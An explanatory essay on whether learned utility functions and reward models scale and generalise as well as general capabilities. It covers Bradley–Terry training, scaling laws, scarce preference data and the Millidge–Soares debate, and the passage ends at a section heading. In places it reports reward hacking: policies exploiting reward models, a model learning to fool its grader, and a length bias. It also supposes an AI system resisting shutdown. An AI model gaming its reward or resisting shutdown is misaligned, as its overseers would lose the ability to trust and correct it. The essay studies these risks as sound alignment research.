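# Do learned utility functions generalise and scale worse than general capabilities?

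## What a learned utility function is and what scaling worse would mean

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In a game such as chess, the rules determine the number. For most real tasks nobody can write down the formula, so AI developers train a neural network to estimate how good an outcome is, usually from records of which of two answers people preferred. This network is a learned utility function. General capabilities are abilities that serve many goals, such as prediction, reasoning, coding and planning, and they have improved steadily as developers trained larger networks on more data. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about whether learned utility functions improve as fast and hold up as well in unfamiliar situations. Beren Millidge, an alignment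 researcher, argued in January 2023 that they should do about as well, since the same kind of network learns both. If he is wrong, an AI system could become much better at bringing outcomes about than at judging how good they are.

An assistant that rebooks travel might have to help a family get to a wedding after a storm cancels their flight. It finds a night bus that arrives four hours before the ceremony and a morning flight that arrives forty minutes before it. Its training data contain many choices people made between itineraries, but not this one. Finding the two routes takes search and planning. Choosing between them means weighing a sleepless night with children against the risk of missing the vows, and the assistant can do that only by extending what it learned from other people's choices.

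### Utility, reward, value and goal

Writers on AI often use these four words interchangeably, which causes confusion when they ask whether "the utility function" generalises. Utility is a numerical ranking of outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and its preferences must not form a cycle (transitivity). If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must consider some gamble between A and C as good as B (continuity). Mixing two options with the same third possibility must not change which of them it prefers (independence). The theorem concerns only choices, so the numbers need not exist inside the agent.

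Reward is a training signal. A reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens behaviour that is followed by high reward and weakens behaviour that is followed by low reward. If a traveller gives an assistant's rebooking five stars and the developer uses that rating in training, the rating is a reward. Value, in the technical sense, is a forecast of future reward, such as the rating the assistant can still expect when one seat is left on the morning flight. A goal is whatever a system's plans aim at, such as arriving before the ceremony. A system may pursue a goal that nobody rewarded, and it may be trained with rewards without making reward its goal.

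A reward model is a network that gives preferred outputs higher scores. Developers use these scores as the reward when they train the policy, the model that acts or writes. A reward model is the nearest thing in current practice to a learned utility function, but the fit is loose. In *Lecture 8* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert argues that almost none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions hold for the people who supply the comparisons. Their preferences drift while they label and depend on how the interface frames the choice. These preferences can be cyclic on complex questions, and they combine many qualities that a reward model must reduce to a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) likewise treats the reward as a modelling device that should not be mistaken for human values.

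Reward models still supply most of the evidence, mainly because they are easier to experiment on. A developer trains the reward model separately from the policy and can vary its size or data while holding the rest fixed. The reward model outputs a number that researchers can check against new human choices, but they have to infer a policy's own goals from its behaviour. However, a reward model is a narrower object of study. One built for a travel assistant would usually score the text of a proposed itinerary, while the family using it cares about the journey.

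### How a reward model is built

Developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position in a text, the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. Beam, a model described in the company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), produces about 152,000 scores at each position. To make the reward model, developers usually replace the last layer with a linear layer that maps the final token's hidden state to a single number (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *WorldPM*, 2025). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same design and calls the new layer a scalar head. The score is read at the final token because the network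 has processed the whole answer only at that point. All the other layers start with their pretrained weights, so the reward model begins with what the language model had already learned.

Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that somebody preferred and an answer that the same person rejected. Comparisons are popular because they are easier to give than scores or ideal answers. In Zhao's example, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still pick the better of two with confidence. If all the rejected answers are plainly bad, the network can reach high accuracy without learning any fine distinction. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) therefore included some pairs in which the stronger of two language models wrote the bad answer and the weaker one wrote the good answer, so that the network could not identify the good answer by its general polish.

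The link from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. The loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss smaller.

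Suppose the reward model gives the night bus a score of 2 and the morning flight a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the bus is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. If the person chose the bus, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose the flight, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Probability given to the human choice | Loss |
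|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, and adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A score of 2 for an itinerary and a score of 2 for a poem therefore do not mean that the two are equally good, which is why Zhao recommends judging reward models by accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour instead of raw scores. The formula also assumes a consistency that people may lack. If A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, then A must score 2 more than C, which gives a preference probability of 0.88. No set of scores can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so training will treat some of those choices as noise.

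The labels also introduce errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a preference label is less authoritative than a mathematics answer key, because annotators work under time pressure and particular instructions, reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The loss function treats careful and careless choices alike. Reward models also no longer all use a scalar head. Generative reward models write out a judgement in words, and implicit ones derive a score from the policy's own probabilities.

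### Reading a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how performance changes with data, parameters or computation. For a language model, performance usually means loss on unseen text: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. When only the quantity of data varies, a common form is

L = E + A·D^(−α).

Here D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that the loss approaches as D grows. The second term is the excess loss above that floor. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows.

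Doubling the data multiplies the excess by 2^(−α). If the exponent α is 0.1, the floor is 1.70 and the current loss is 2.20, the excess is 0.50. One doubling multiplies it by 0.933, leaving 0.467 and a loss of about 2.17. Halving the excess takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much data. If the exponent is 0.3, one doubling removes 19% of the excess, and about ten times as much data halves it.

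"Scaling worse" can therefore mean having a smaller α, a larger A or a higher E. A reward model with a smaller α than the language model it is compared with falls further behind with every doubling of the data. If α is the same and A is larger, the ratio of their excess losses stays constant, but making up the difference can take far more data. At an exponent of 0.1, a model with twice the A needs 1,024 times the data to reach the same excess loss. More data of the same sort will not remove the shortfall from a higher E, which may not be due to a flaw in the network. If people split 73 to 27 over a pair, a model that predicts the split exactly still averages a loss of 0.58 on it, against 0.69 for a model that gives each option a probability of 50%.

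When model size varies as well, the usual approximation is L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), where N is the number of parameters. Zhao uses it to separate two bottlenecks. A small model on plentiful data runs out of capacity, and a large model on scarce data has more parameters than the data can train well. The second bottleneck is the main concern for preference learning. If the data term dominates, a study that enlarges the reward model but keeps the comparisons at a few tens of thousands may find almost no improvement, and this would be little evidence about whether preferences are hard to learn. Zhao also stresses that these laws are regularities within one experimental set-up. A change of data mixture, optimiser or test can break them, so the best check is to predict the result of a larger run before doing it.

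A language model's text loss and a reward model's accuracy have different scales and limits, so the steepness of their curves can't be compared directly. A model that guessed uniformly among Beam's 152,000 tokens would have a text loss of about 11.9, while a reward model that guesses is right half the time. Text loss can keep falling by small amounts as long as the model's probabilities improve. Accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, or lower if some test labels are wrong or disputed, and it depends only on which answer scored higher. If the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 1 to 3, the reward model's loss on that pair falls from 0.31 to 0.05 but its accuracy doesn't change. If the gap moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.74 to 0.64, but the pair switches from wrong to right. A smooth improvement in loss can therefore appear as a plateau or a jump in accuracy.

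Using loss for both removes only part of the difficulty. Bradley–Terry loss and text loss are both negative log-probabilities, but the first is averaged over pairs and the second over tokens, and each has its own minimum. Doubling the data also means twice as many comparisons for the first but twice as much text for the second. The cleaner experiments use the same measure on different kinds of judgement, for instance by having the same reward models rank answers that have a checkable solution and answers that differ only in taste.

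### Four comparisons

The most direct comparison is improvement per unit of data or parameters. An experimenter trains reward models of several sizes on several amounts of preference data, fits a curve to the results, and compares it with the curve for some ordinary ability of the same base models. The second curve is often missing. It is necessary because a reward model's gain of two points of accuracy per doubling could be poor or very good, depending on how much the base model's other abilities improve with the same doubling.

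A network can improve steadily on pairs like those it trained on and still fail on others, so transfer to new data is a separate question. Test data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source or kind of situation than the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on one standard benchmark, RewardBench, from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably raise scores on other preference benchmarks. Judging whether utility functions generalise worse than capabilities also requires measuring how well capabilities transfer. If a reward model's accuracy drops from 80% to 65% on unfamiliar prompts, and the same network's accuracy at mathematics drops just as much on problems equally far from its training, then its utility function generalises no worse than its mathematical ability.

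A harder test is whether a learned utility function is robust when something optimises against its score. In the simplest procedure, best-of-N, a policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a flaw that causes the reward model to score it very highly. Among a hundred independent answers, the probability that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the system will tend to keep that answer. The reward model can therefore have excellent average accuracy while the selected answers are poor. For a related reason, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy a proxy for a proxy, because training rewards correct classification of pairs but developers want a better policy.

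Experimenters measure the damage with two scores: a proxy reward, which the procedure optimises, and a gold reward, which they trust and use only to supply labels and check the result. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a fixed reward model with 70 billion parameters provides the gold reward. It labels between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which are used to train proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The same problem occurs in production. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that under its first recipe for training on conversational quality, the policy's ratings peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Developers commonly respond with a KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This keeps the policy's answers closer to the kind the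 reward model was trained on.

The remaining comparison is between the utility a system was taught and the utility it acts on. A reward model only scores outputs. The policy trained against it is a separate network, which may learn the intended aim, a rough substitute, or an aim that happened to earn the same rewards during training. The travel assistant might say, when asked, that this family would rather take the bus, but then book the flight because the airline's website is easier to operate. To count this as a failure of utility rather than skill, an experimenter has to show that the assistant could have booked the bus. Evidence about reward models is only indirect evidence of whether a policy acts on the utility it was taught, and good scores on other tests do not settle the question.

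### How much preference data there is

All four comparisons are complicated by how much more pretraining text there is than human preference data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, and Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one of the best-known open sets of human preference data, has just over 40,000 samples, or about one for every 800 million tokens of DeepSeek's text. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was trained on 82,000 pairs, including that set or an earlier version of it.

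Larger collections exist, but they reach that size by getting most of their labels without paid annotators. Wang and colleagues took 15 million pairs from votes on an internet forum. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs, the largest curated preference collection they knew of in 2025, and kept 26 million for training. Human annotators worked only in the first stage, which produced about one million pairs, and language models did much of the labelling in that stage too. In the second stage, models did all the labelling and filtering. If each of the 26 million pairs were 1,000 tokens long, including its prompt, they would total 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used for pretraining.

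Cost explains much of this. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000 and says that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. The labels also become outdated, because a policy in training soon produces answers unlike those that people judged. Reflection collected new labels every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts each time with five annotators per pair, a rate of fewer than 8,000 prompts a year. Its annotators valued thorough coverage most when they judged early, weak versions of the model, and gave more weight to focus as the model improved. DeepSeek has economised further. For tasks that programs cannot check, it replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

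The raw ratio of tokens to comparisons overstates how short of data preference learning is, since a reward model inherits its base model's pretraining and uses the comparisons mainly to learn which of the features it can already recognise are the ones people prefer. But capabilities also have a source of data that preferences mostly lack. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, so developers can generate training signals without asking anyone. Beam's reinforcement learning ran through more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, some scored by programs and others by model judges. A reward model that lags after 40,000 human comparisons may therefore be lagging because it has too little data. To test whether preferences are inherently harder to learn, an experimenter has to increase the number of comparisons without lowering the quality of the labels.

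## The argument from shared architecture and the replies to it

Millidge's argument starts with where a capable agent would get a utility function. He thought the argument might fail in two ways, one being that there is too little data.

### Why developers have to train the function

Writers on AI risk have often pictured an agent as a fixed utility function combined with a planner that observes the world, makes plans and predicts their outcomes. The planner would work equally well with any utility function. The agent scores the predicted outcomes with its utility function and carries out the plan with the highest score. Millidge objected that this picture assumes a function that can consistently score any state of the world, and that nobody knows how to write one.

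He tried it with a goal that is easy to state, maximising the number of paperclips. If the utility function takes the agent's sensor readings as input, paperclips count only while the agent is looking at them, so the agent does best by staring at a pile of them. A new camera would also change the meaning of every input. If the function instead takes the agent's internal picture of the world as input, paperclips behind the agent still count, but the programmer has to know in advance how a far more capable future system will represent a paperclip. That representation will also change as the agent learns, so a function that fitted the old one may not fit the new one.

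Even in chess and Go, where the rules determine who has won, a program that looks several moves ahead has to compare unfinished games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did this with a trained network that estimated which side was winning. Millidge admitted that he could not prove that a hand-written function is impossible for complex goals. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that developers cannot write one for most of what they want, and so have to train it on examples.

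### From the same networks to the same reach

The rest of the argument is that developers will train the utility function with the same kind of deep network, and much the same methods, as they use for the agent's other abilities. These networks improve in regular ways as they grow, and they cope well with concepts that have no sharp definition. Millidge's example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that already had a decent grasp of everyday morality. A learned utility function should therefore generalise about as far as the agent's capabilities do. Developers could also correct it after deployment by giving it new examples.

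Much of the argument's force comes from an inconsistency Millidge saw in the opposing view. People who expect alignment to fail as AI systems grow assume that the intended utility function will break down in unfamiliar situations, but they tend to assume that the unintended one the system learns instead will work everywhere. If the same kind of network learns both functions, each should have limits.

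In a footnote he allowed that utility functions might generalise or scale much worse than capabilities if there is too little "utility data" or if they are inherently difficult to model. He saw no clear evidence for either, and he counted the shared architecture as a reason to doubt both. This is an architectural prior, meaning an expectation about what a network will learn easily, based on its design and training method before anyone has seen results. Such a prior is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the two tasks. It should count for less once we know of other differences between them, and the amount of data is already one.

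### Is judging easier than acting?

In 2024 Millidge went further and argued that alignment should generalise better than capabilities, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. A paper on training chatbots had prompted this with its conjecture that a reward model usually generalises better than the policy. Millidge gave five reasons for his view.

One of Millidge's arguments was that reward models are often small and easy to train, sometimes no more than a linear layer on top of the model that acts. But the layer's size is a poor measure of the task's difficulty. If the hidden state contains 8,192 numbers, the layer has about 8,192 weights, but it uses features computed by billions of other weights. A language model's last layer is also linear, even though predicting text is hard. When a small reward layer works well, it shows that pretraining has already produced features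 that track people's preferences, at least on the pairs tested. That helps Millidge's case, since a developer gets those features without paying for labels. It does not show that preferences would be easy to learn without those features, or that the same features track preferences in untested situations.

Millidge also thought that a judge can safely be cautious. A system that can't tell whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and will usually come to little harm, whereas a system acting in an unpredictable world has to explore and handle its uncertainty correctly to get anything done. But caution only works when there is an acceptable option. The family at the airport has none, because turning down both the night bus and the morning flight means missing the wedding. A cautious judge also has to recognise that it is uncertain, and a reward model can be confident when it is wrong.

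The theoretical reason comes from computer science, where checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. Verifying a proof line by line, for example, is much easier than discovering it. But a proof checker is given the rules of inference, whereas a reward model has to learn the standard it applies. Judging a plan also requires prediction. To say whether the family should take the flight, the assistant has to estimate how likely traffic is to use up the forty-minute margin, and that estimate draws on the same capabilities as planning. Whether models judge better than they generate has to be tested by experiment.

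The remaining two reasons are about people. Most human troubles, Millidge observed, come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Young children also know what they like long before they can arrange to have it. These observations are suggestive, but they concern people judging their own experiences, whereas a travel assistant has to judge other people's experiences from a description. Adults are also less reliable judges than Millidge suggests. What people say they want, what they choose, how happy they report being and what they prefer in hindsight often disagree, so it isn't obvious which of these a correct judge would match.

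Millidge concluded that a model learns values in pretraining with almost no extra effort, because people write about them so much. He still expected problems if a policy was optimised directly against a much weaker reward model without constraints.

### Why capabilities might generalise further

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, had argued the opposite. He expected that some AI system would eventually become good at subjects far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that whatever had kept it aligned until then would not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn".

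His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this produced hunger and sexual desire. It also produced abilities that turned out to work for building rockets, which no ancestor had needed to do. People eventually became able to reason about genetic fitness, but they did not make it their aim. They still eat and have sex for other reasons, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without producing descendants.

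Soares argues that capabilities generalise better than aims because good thinking has a common structure that good aims lack. Very different tasks require accurate beliefs and plans that work, so training tends to push systems towards similar skills. Those skills can serve many different goals, and nothing comparable pushes a system towards the goals its developers intended. Skilled planning can even work against the developers' intentions. For example, training a system to accept being switched off conflicts with nearly any goal the system might have, because it can achieve little once it is off.

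The evolutionary precedent is weaker than the explanation. Natural selection could not choose what its subjects learned or inspect their brains, and developers can do both to some degree. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have tied their desires to, whereas a pretrained language model has absorbed a great deal about human values before anyone tries to align it. Some critics add that people still pursue most of what selection could act on directly, such as food, status and children. These objections do not affect the point about the free parameter, which does not depend on evolution.

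#### Description length and pointers

Other pessimists, meaning people who expect capabilities to generalise further than learned utility functions, have restated that point in terms of description length, the size of the shortest complete specification of something. They argue that intelligence rests on a few simple principles, while a full account of what humans want is long and messy. They therefore expect a training process that favours simple solutions to find a good approximation of general intelligence first.

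Optimists reply that alignment training only has to point to a description of human values that the model already contains, much as a short address can pick out a large building. As evidence, they note that pretraining GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarise text cost thousands. If V stands for human values and W for everything a pretrained model has learned, pessimists are talking about K(V), the description length of V, and optimists about K(V | W), the description length of V given W. K(V | W) can be small even when K(V) is enormous.

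A simple calculation shows both how far the pointer reply goes and where it stops. Suppose a model contains a million candidate concepts that training might select, and one of them is the right one. Naming it takes only 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If every label is correct, a standard result in learning theory gives the number of comparisons that is enough to train on:

n = (ln m + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

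Here m is the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all n comparisons will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new comparisons from the same source. For a million candidates, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, n is about 1,700, and developers have many times more comparisons than that.

The guarantee covers only comparisons from the same source as the training set. "What is good for the traveller" and "what the traveller will rate highly" may agree on every pair in that set but differ in a situation it doesn't contain, and no number of further pairs of the same kind will separate them. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators consistently prefer a confident tone, extra labels will strengthen the case for the wrong concept. A pointer that takes little data to learn can therefore still pick out a concept close to the intended one,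 and the small amount of data needed doesn't show which concept it picked out.

#### Feedback from the world

The most developed pessimistic argument, which appeared in 2026, is about feedback. Training rarely works exactly as designed, because labels contain errors, environments have bugs, and models find strategies nobody foresaw. Models still become more capable under these conditions. If a developer means to train a model on weather records and loads the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will learn less about the weather but still become more knowledgeable. Even a model that learns to fool its grader may have to become cleverer to do so. Almost any training therefore rewards some general skill, but it rewards the intended values only if it is accurate and deliberate. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a model that values sincerity will score worse than one that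 doesn't, and training will select against it.

The argument also applies after training, when an agent can correct its own errors of skill. Suppose a model has learned from an accidental pattern in its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. Later, it uses a logarithm while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm. The wrong first digit makes the result inconsistent with the other figures, or makes the simulation behave absurdly, and the model can trace the fault and redo the calculation without the habit. It has reason to do this whatever its goal, since it needs the right answer to succeed.

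Suppose the training data contained a similar flaw about values, so that the model learned to be kind but also to make people depend on it emotionally. The model may come to notice this tendency, but no calculation fails because of it, and whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values. It might stop encouraging dependence, or it might stop being kind. A desire to have the values its trainers intended would help, but instilling that desire accurately is the same problem the trainers began with.

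This argument is a good reason to expect a difference, and it doesn't depend on architecture. But it exaggerates how closely the difference matches the distinction between skills and values. Many skills also get little feedback from the world. A thirty-year forecast can be wrong for decades before anyone finds out, and a poor sense of which research questions matter may never produce an obvious failure. Values, meanwhile, get some outside correction as long as people can see mistakes and retrain the system, as Reflection did when it collected new preference labels every two weeks. The argument does establish that this correction depends on people continuing to supply it and being able to recognise what they are correcting. In Millidge's terms, it explains why good utility data might stay scarce even when other data are plentiful.

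### What a shared architecture settles

Two networks of the same design can represent the same range of functions, and the same training method will favour the same kinds of solution in both. But the amount of data each needs also depends on the function it has to learn, how accurate the labels are and which situations they cover.

Experiments on ordinary machine-learning tasks support this separation. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports learning curves that follow power laws in every domain tested, but with exponents that differ between applications. Better architectures and optimisers lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, and different models for the same domain had equally steep curves. The exponent seems to depend more on the task and its data than on the network. Two tasks with different exponents would therefore improve at different rates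 as the data grew, even with identical networks.

That is a serious problem for the step from "same architecture" to "same scaling". It is not evidence that preferences are learned more slowly, because the experiments did not include them. The experiments also date from before developers routinely fine-tuned one large pretrained network for everything, which might bring the curves closer together. The results do support Millidge more narrowly, by suggesting that learning a utility function should follow a regular curve that developers can measure and extrapolate.

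A different difficulty comes from what the data covers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that the usual theorems of learning theory assume a fixed loss function and a fixed distribution of examples, and bound how much worse a model will do on new examples from that distribution than on its training examples. They do not guarantee that a model with low loss will do what people wanted. In their driving example, a model that imitates human drivers can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where drivers position themselves on wide, empty roads, while becoming more dangerous in rare emergencies.

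A travel assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 involves a traveller with a serious medical need. A new reward model that lowers the loss by 0.01 on ordinary comparisons and raises it by 2 on the medical ones would still rank as better on average loss, which falls by about 0.008.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose treating the developer's intention as a large collection of requirements. Each requirement has its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss, and extra success on one cannot make up for failure on another. A developer trains the model on some requirements and tests it on unseen ones. The developer therefore needs enough requirements as well as enough examples, and a million more ordinary itineraries would add examples but no new requirements. Their simplest method uses 3,506 new requirements, with ten examples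 of each, to estimate within 0.1 and with 95% confidence how far success on the training requirements overstates success on requirements in general. The theorem assumes that someone can draw requirements fairly from everything people care about, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose them.

Their theory allows for failures in capabilities as well as values, since tests of capabilities can also have gaps in coverage. Code can pass every test its developer supplies and still contain a bug. They contrast this with tasks such as proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound checker accepts exactly what the user wants. Many capabilities have something close to such a checker, but it is hard to think of a value that does.

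An earlier theoretical result supports Millidge's other exception, inherent difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to work out what people want from what they do. People plan imperfectly, so their behaviour reflects both their preferences and their mistakes. A traveller who keeps booking tight connections may dislike waiting in airports, or may dislike missing flights and underestimate delays. Both explanations can fit every booking. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which explanation is correct. They also proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it cannot rule out explanations that would lead to very bad choices on the person's behalf. An observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

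More data and larger networks don't remove this ambiguity, so it is a more serious difficulty than slow learning. A network can predict the traveller's bookings perfectly without the right explanation for them, but it needs that explanation to score what would be good for the traveller. Training on comparisons resolves the ambiguity by assuming that whatever the annotator chose is better, apart from random error. A reward model can therefore scale as well as any other predictor and still learn the wrong target.

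### Knowing values and pursuing them

The two sides do not always mean the same thing by alignment. Millidge's 2024 argument is mainly about whether a system can tell good outcomes from bad ones, while Soares is concerned with what the system pursues. He imagined a team that trains an AI system on moral dilemmas, finds that it answers them as well as any other questions, and concludes that alignment was easy. In his view the team has learned almost nothing, because a system can give correct answers about human values without being motivated by them. He acknowledged the awkward consequence that, if good moral judgement is not evidence against his view, most people who doubt it will have little reason to change their minds, in either direction, until very late.

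Millidge's earlier argument concerns agents whose planner consults the learned utility function before every decision. Such an agent pursues whatever the function scores highly, so it will pursue the right things if the function generalises well. In most current assistants, the policy acts without consulting the reward model, and Millidge wrote in 2024 that he did not fully understand how to instil values in that kind of system. Even a perfect reward model would not settle whether the policy pursues what the model scores highly. Researchers have built simple agents that stay competent in new environments but pursue the wrong goal.

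"Generalises further" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a trait, once a system has it, keeps working in a wider range of situations, or that ordinary training is more likely to produce the trait in a robust form. A person can consistently believe that a thoroughly honest system would stay honest almost anywhere and that training on human feedback often fails to produce such a system.

Byrnes (2025), in *Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review*, agrees with optimists that a robust motivation to be helpful could guide an AI system through many kinds of situation. Pessimists, he says, ask whether the motivation is robust enough to survive once the system learns on its own without limit. By this he means a cycle of generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them, as humans did when they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. Each round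 could change the system's concepts and the options open to it. Byrnes argued in January 2025 that observing publicly available models could not settle the dispute, because they did not yet learn this way to any significant degree. He attributed most of their improvement to people retraining them.

A reader replied that if each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find and fix alignment failures as they appear. Byrnes agreed that the change might take a couple of years, but expected people to waste the time. Experiments on current systems can test whether learned utility functions keep up with capabilities under changes that experimenters know how to create, but the pessimists' main prediction is about a larger change.

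In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour shifted on others. The values came from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained on 49 values and tested on 66, using more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Training reliably strengthened the targeted value, but the verbal descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The best predictors based on the models' internal activations reached 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for any measure that treats the effect of one value on another as the same in both directions.

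This fits the distinction between knowing a value and pursuing it, since a value's meaning in words poorly predicted what a model did after training on it. It doesn't show that values generalise worse than skills, because Liu, Bhatia and colleagues did not train the same models on one skill at a time and measure the effects on other skills, which might have produced a similarly irregular pattern. They also found that the models' internal representations of the 66 values had much the same structure across model families and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84, so the side effects may be regular enough for developers to learn to predict.

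### What happens when the function breaks

Millidge thought that a failure to generalise would also limit the damage. Like best-of-N selection, a planner tends to pick plans that the reward model has scored too highly. If these errors are noise, he argued, the resulting actions will be incoherent, and the system will be unable to pursue a strange goal effectively. The accuracy of its utility function would limit its power to optimise.

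One reader of his argument objected that a planner behaves coherently with respect to whatever function it maximises. For example, a utility function that broke by coming to depend only on the agent's sensor readings would still give the agent a stable goal, controlling those readings, but the function would no longer be the one its developers wanted.

Which of them is right depends on the form of the error. The learned score of a plan is u + e, where u is the plan's true utility and e is the reward model's error. If e varies at random between plans, the highest-scoring plans have nothing in common except a favourable error, and the agent's behaviour will look erratic, as Millidge expected. But suppose the reward model adds half a point for every reassuring phrase in an itinerary, and true utility runs from 0 to 5. Ordinary itineraries contain at most two such phrases, so the error on them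 is never more than one point and hardly anyone notices it. A policy that learns to include forty gains 20 points, more than any real improvement to the journey could earn. It will then pursue reassuring phrases consistently and with all its skill.

Annotators with shared habits would be expected to make systematic errors of this kind, so incoherence is not much of a safeguard. Millidge also suggested training the reward model to estimate its own uncertainty, so that an agent in situations unlike the training data would have no strong preference between actions. That could help with the forty phrases, since no itinerary in the training data looked like that. It would help much less with an error found throughout the data, such as a preference for confident answers, because the reward model would have thousands of examples supporting its mistake.

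## Reward models for summaries and dialogue, 2020 to 2022

When Millidge made his argument, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the first measurements of how reward models improve with more data and parameters. They mainly wanted to build better language models, and none set out to compare learned utility functions with other abilities. Their results still give an initial idea of how quickly networks learn preferences, and one experiment came close to making that comparison.

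### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired annotators to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

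The experiment covered only three doublings of data, which raised accuracy by about 3.3 points, but more than six doublings of model size, which raised it by about 11. At that rate, gaining another ten points from data alone would take about nine more doublings, or roughly 35 million comparisons. That looks slow, but accuracy had little room to improve, since two annotators judging the same pair agreed only 72% of the time and the model with 6.7 billion parameters was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

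The reward models also generalised to summaries of news articles, which were not in their comparison data. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with annotators on 66.5% of pairs, while annotators agreed with each other on 66.9%. A 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with annotators on 62.4%.

However, a good average could hide a large systematic error. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The model had learned to favour length, an error that a policy could exploit. Policies optimised too hard against an earlier version of the reward model produced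 worse summaries.

Another result bears on Millidge's claim that pretraining supplies values with almost no extra effort. Stiennon and colleagues tried judging pairs of summaries by picking the one to which a language model assigned the higher probability. On summaries written by policies trained with human feedback, this method agreed with annotators no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. Larger language models did not reliably do better. The models may still have contained the relevant knowledge, since a likely summary is not necessarily a good one, but extracting it took human comparisons.

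### Ranking compared with imitation

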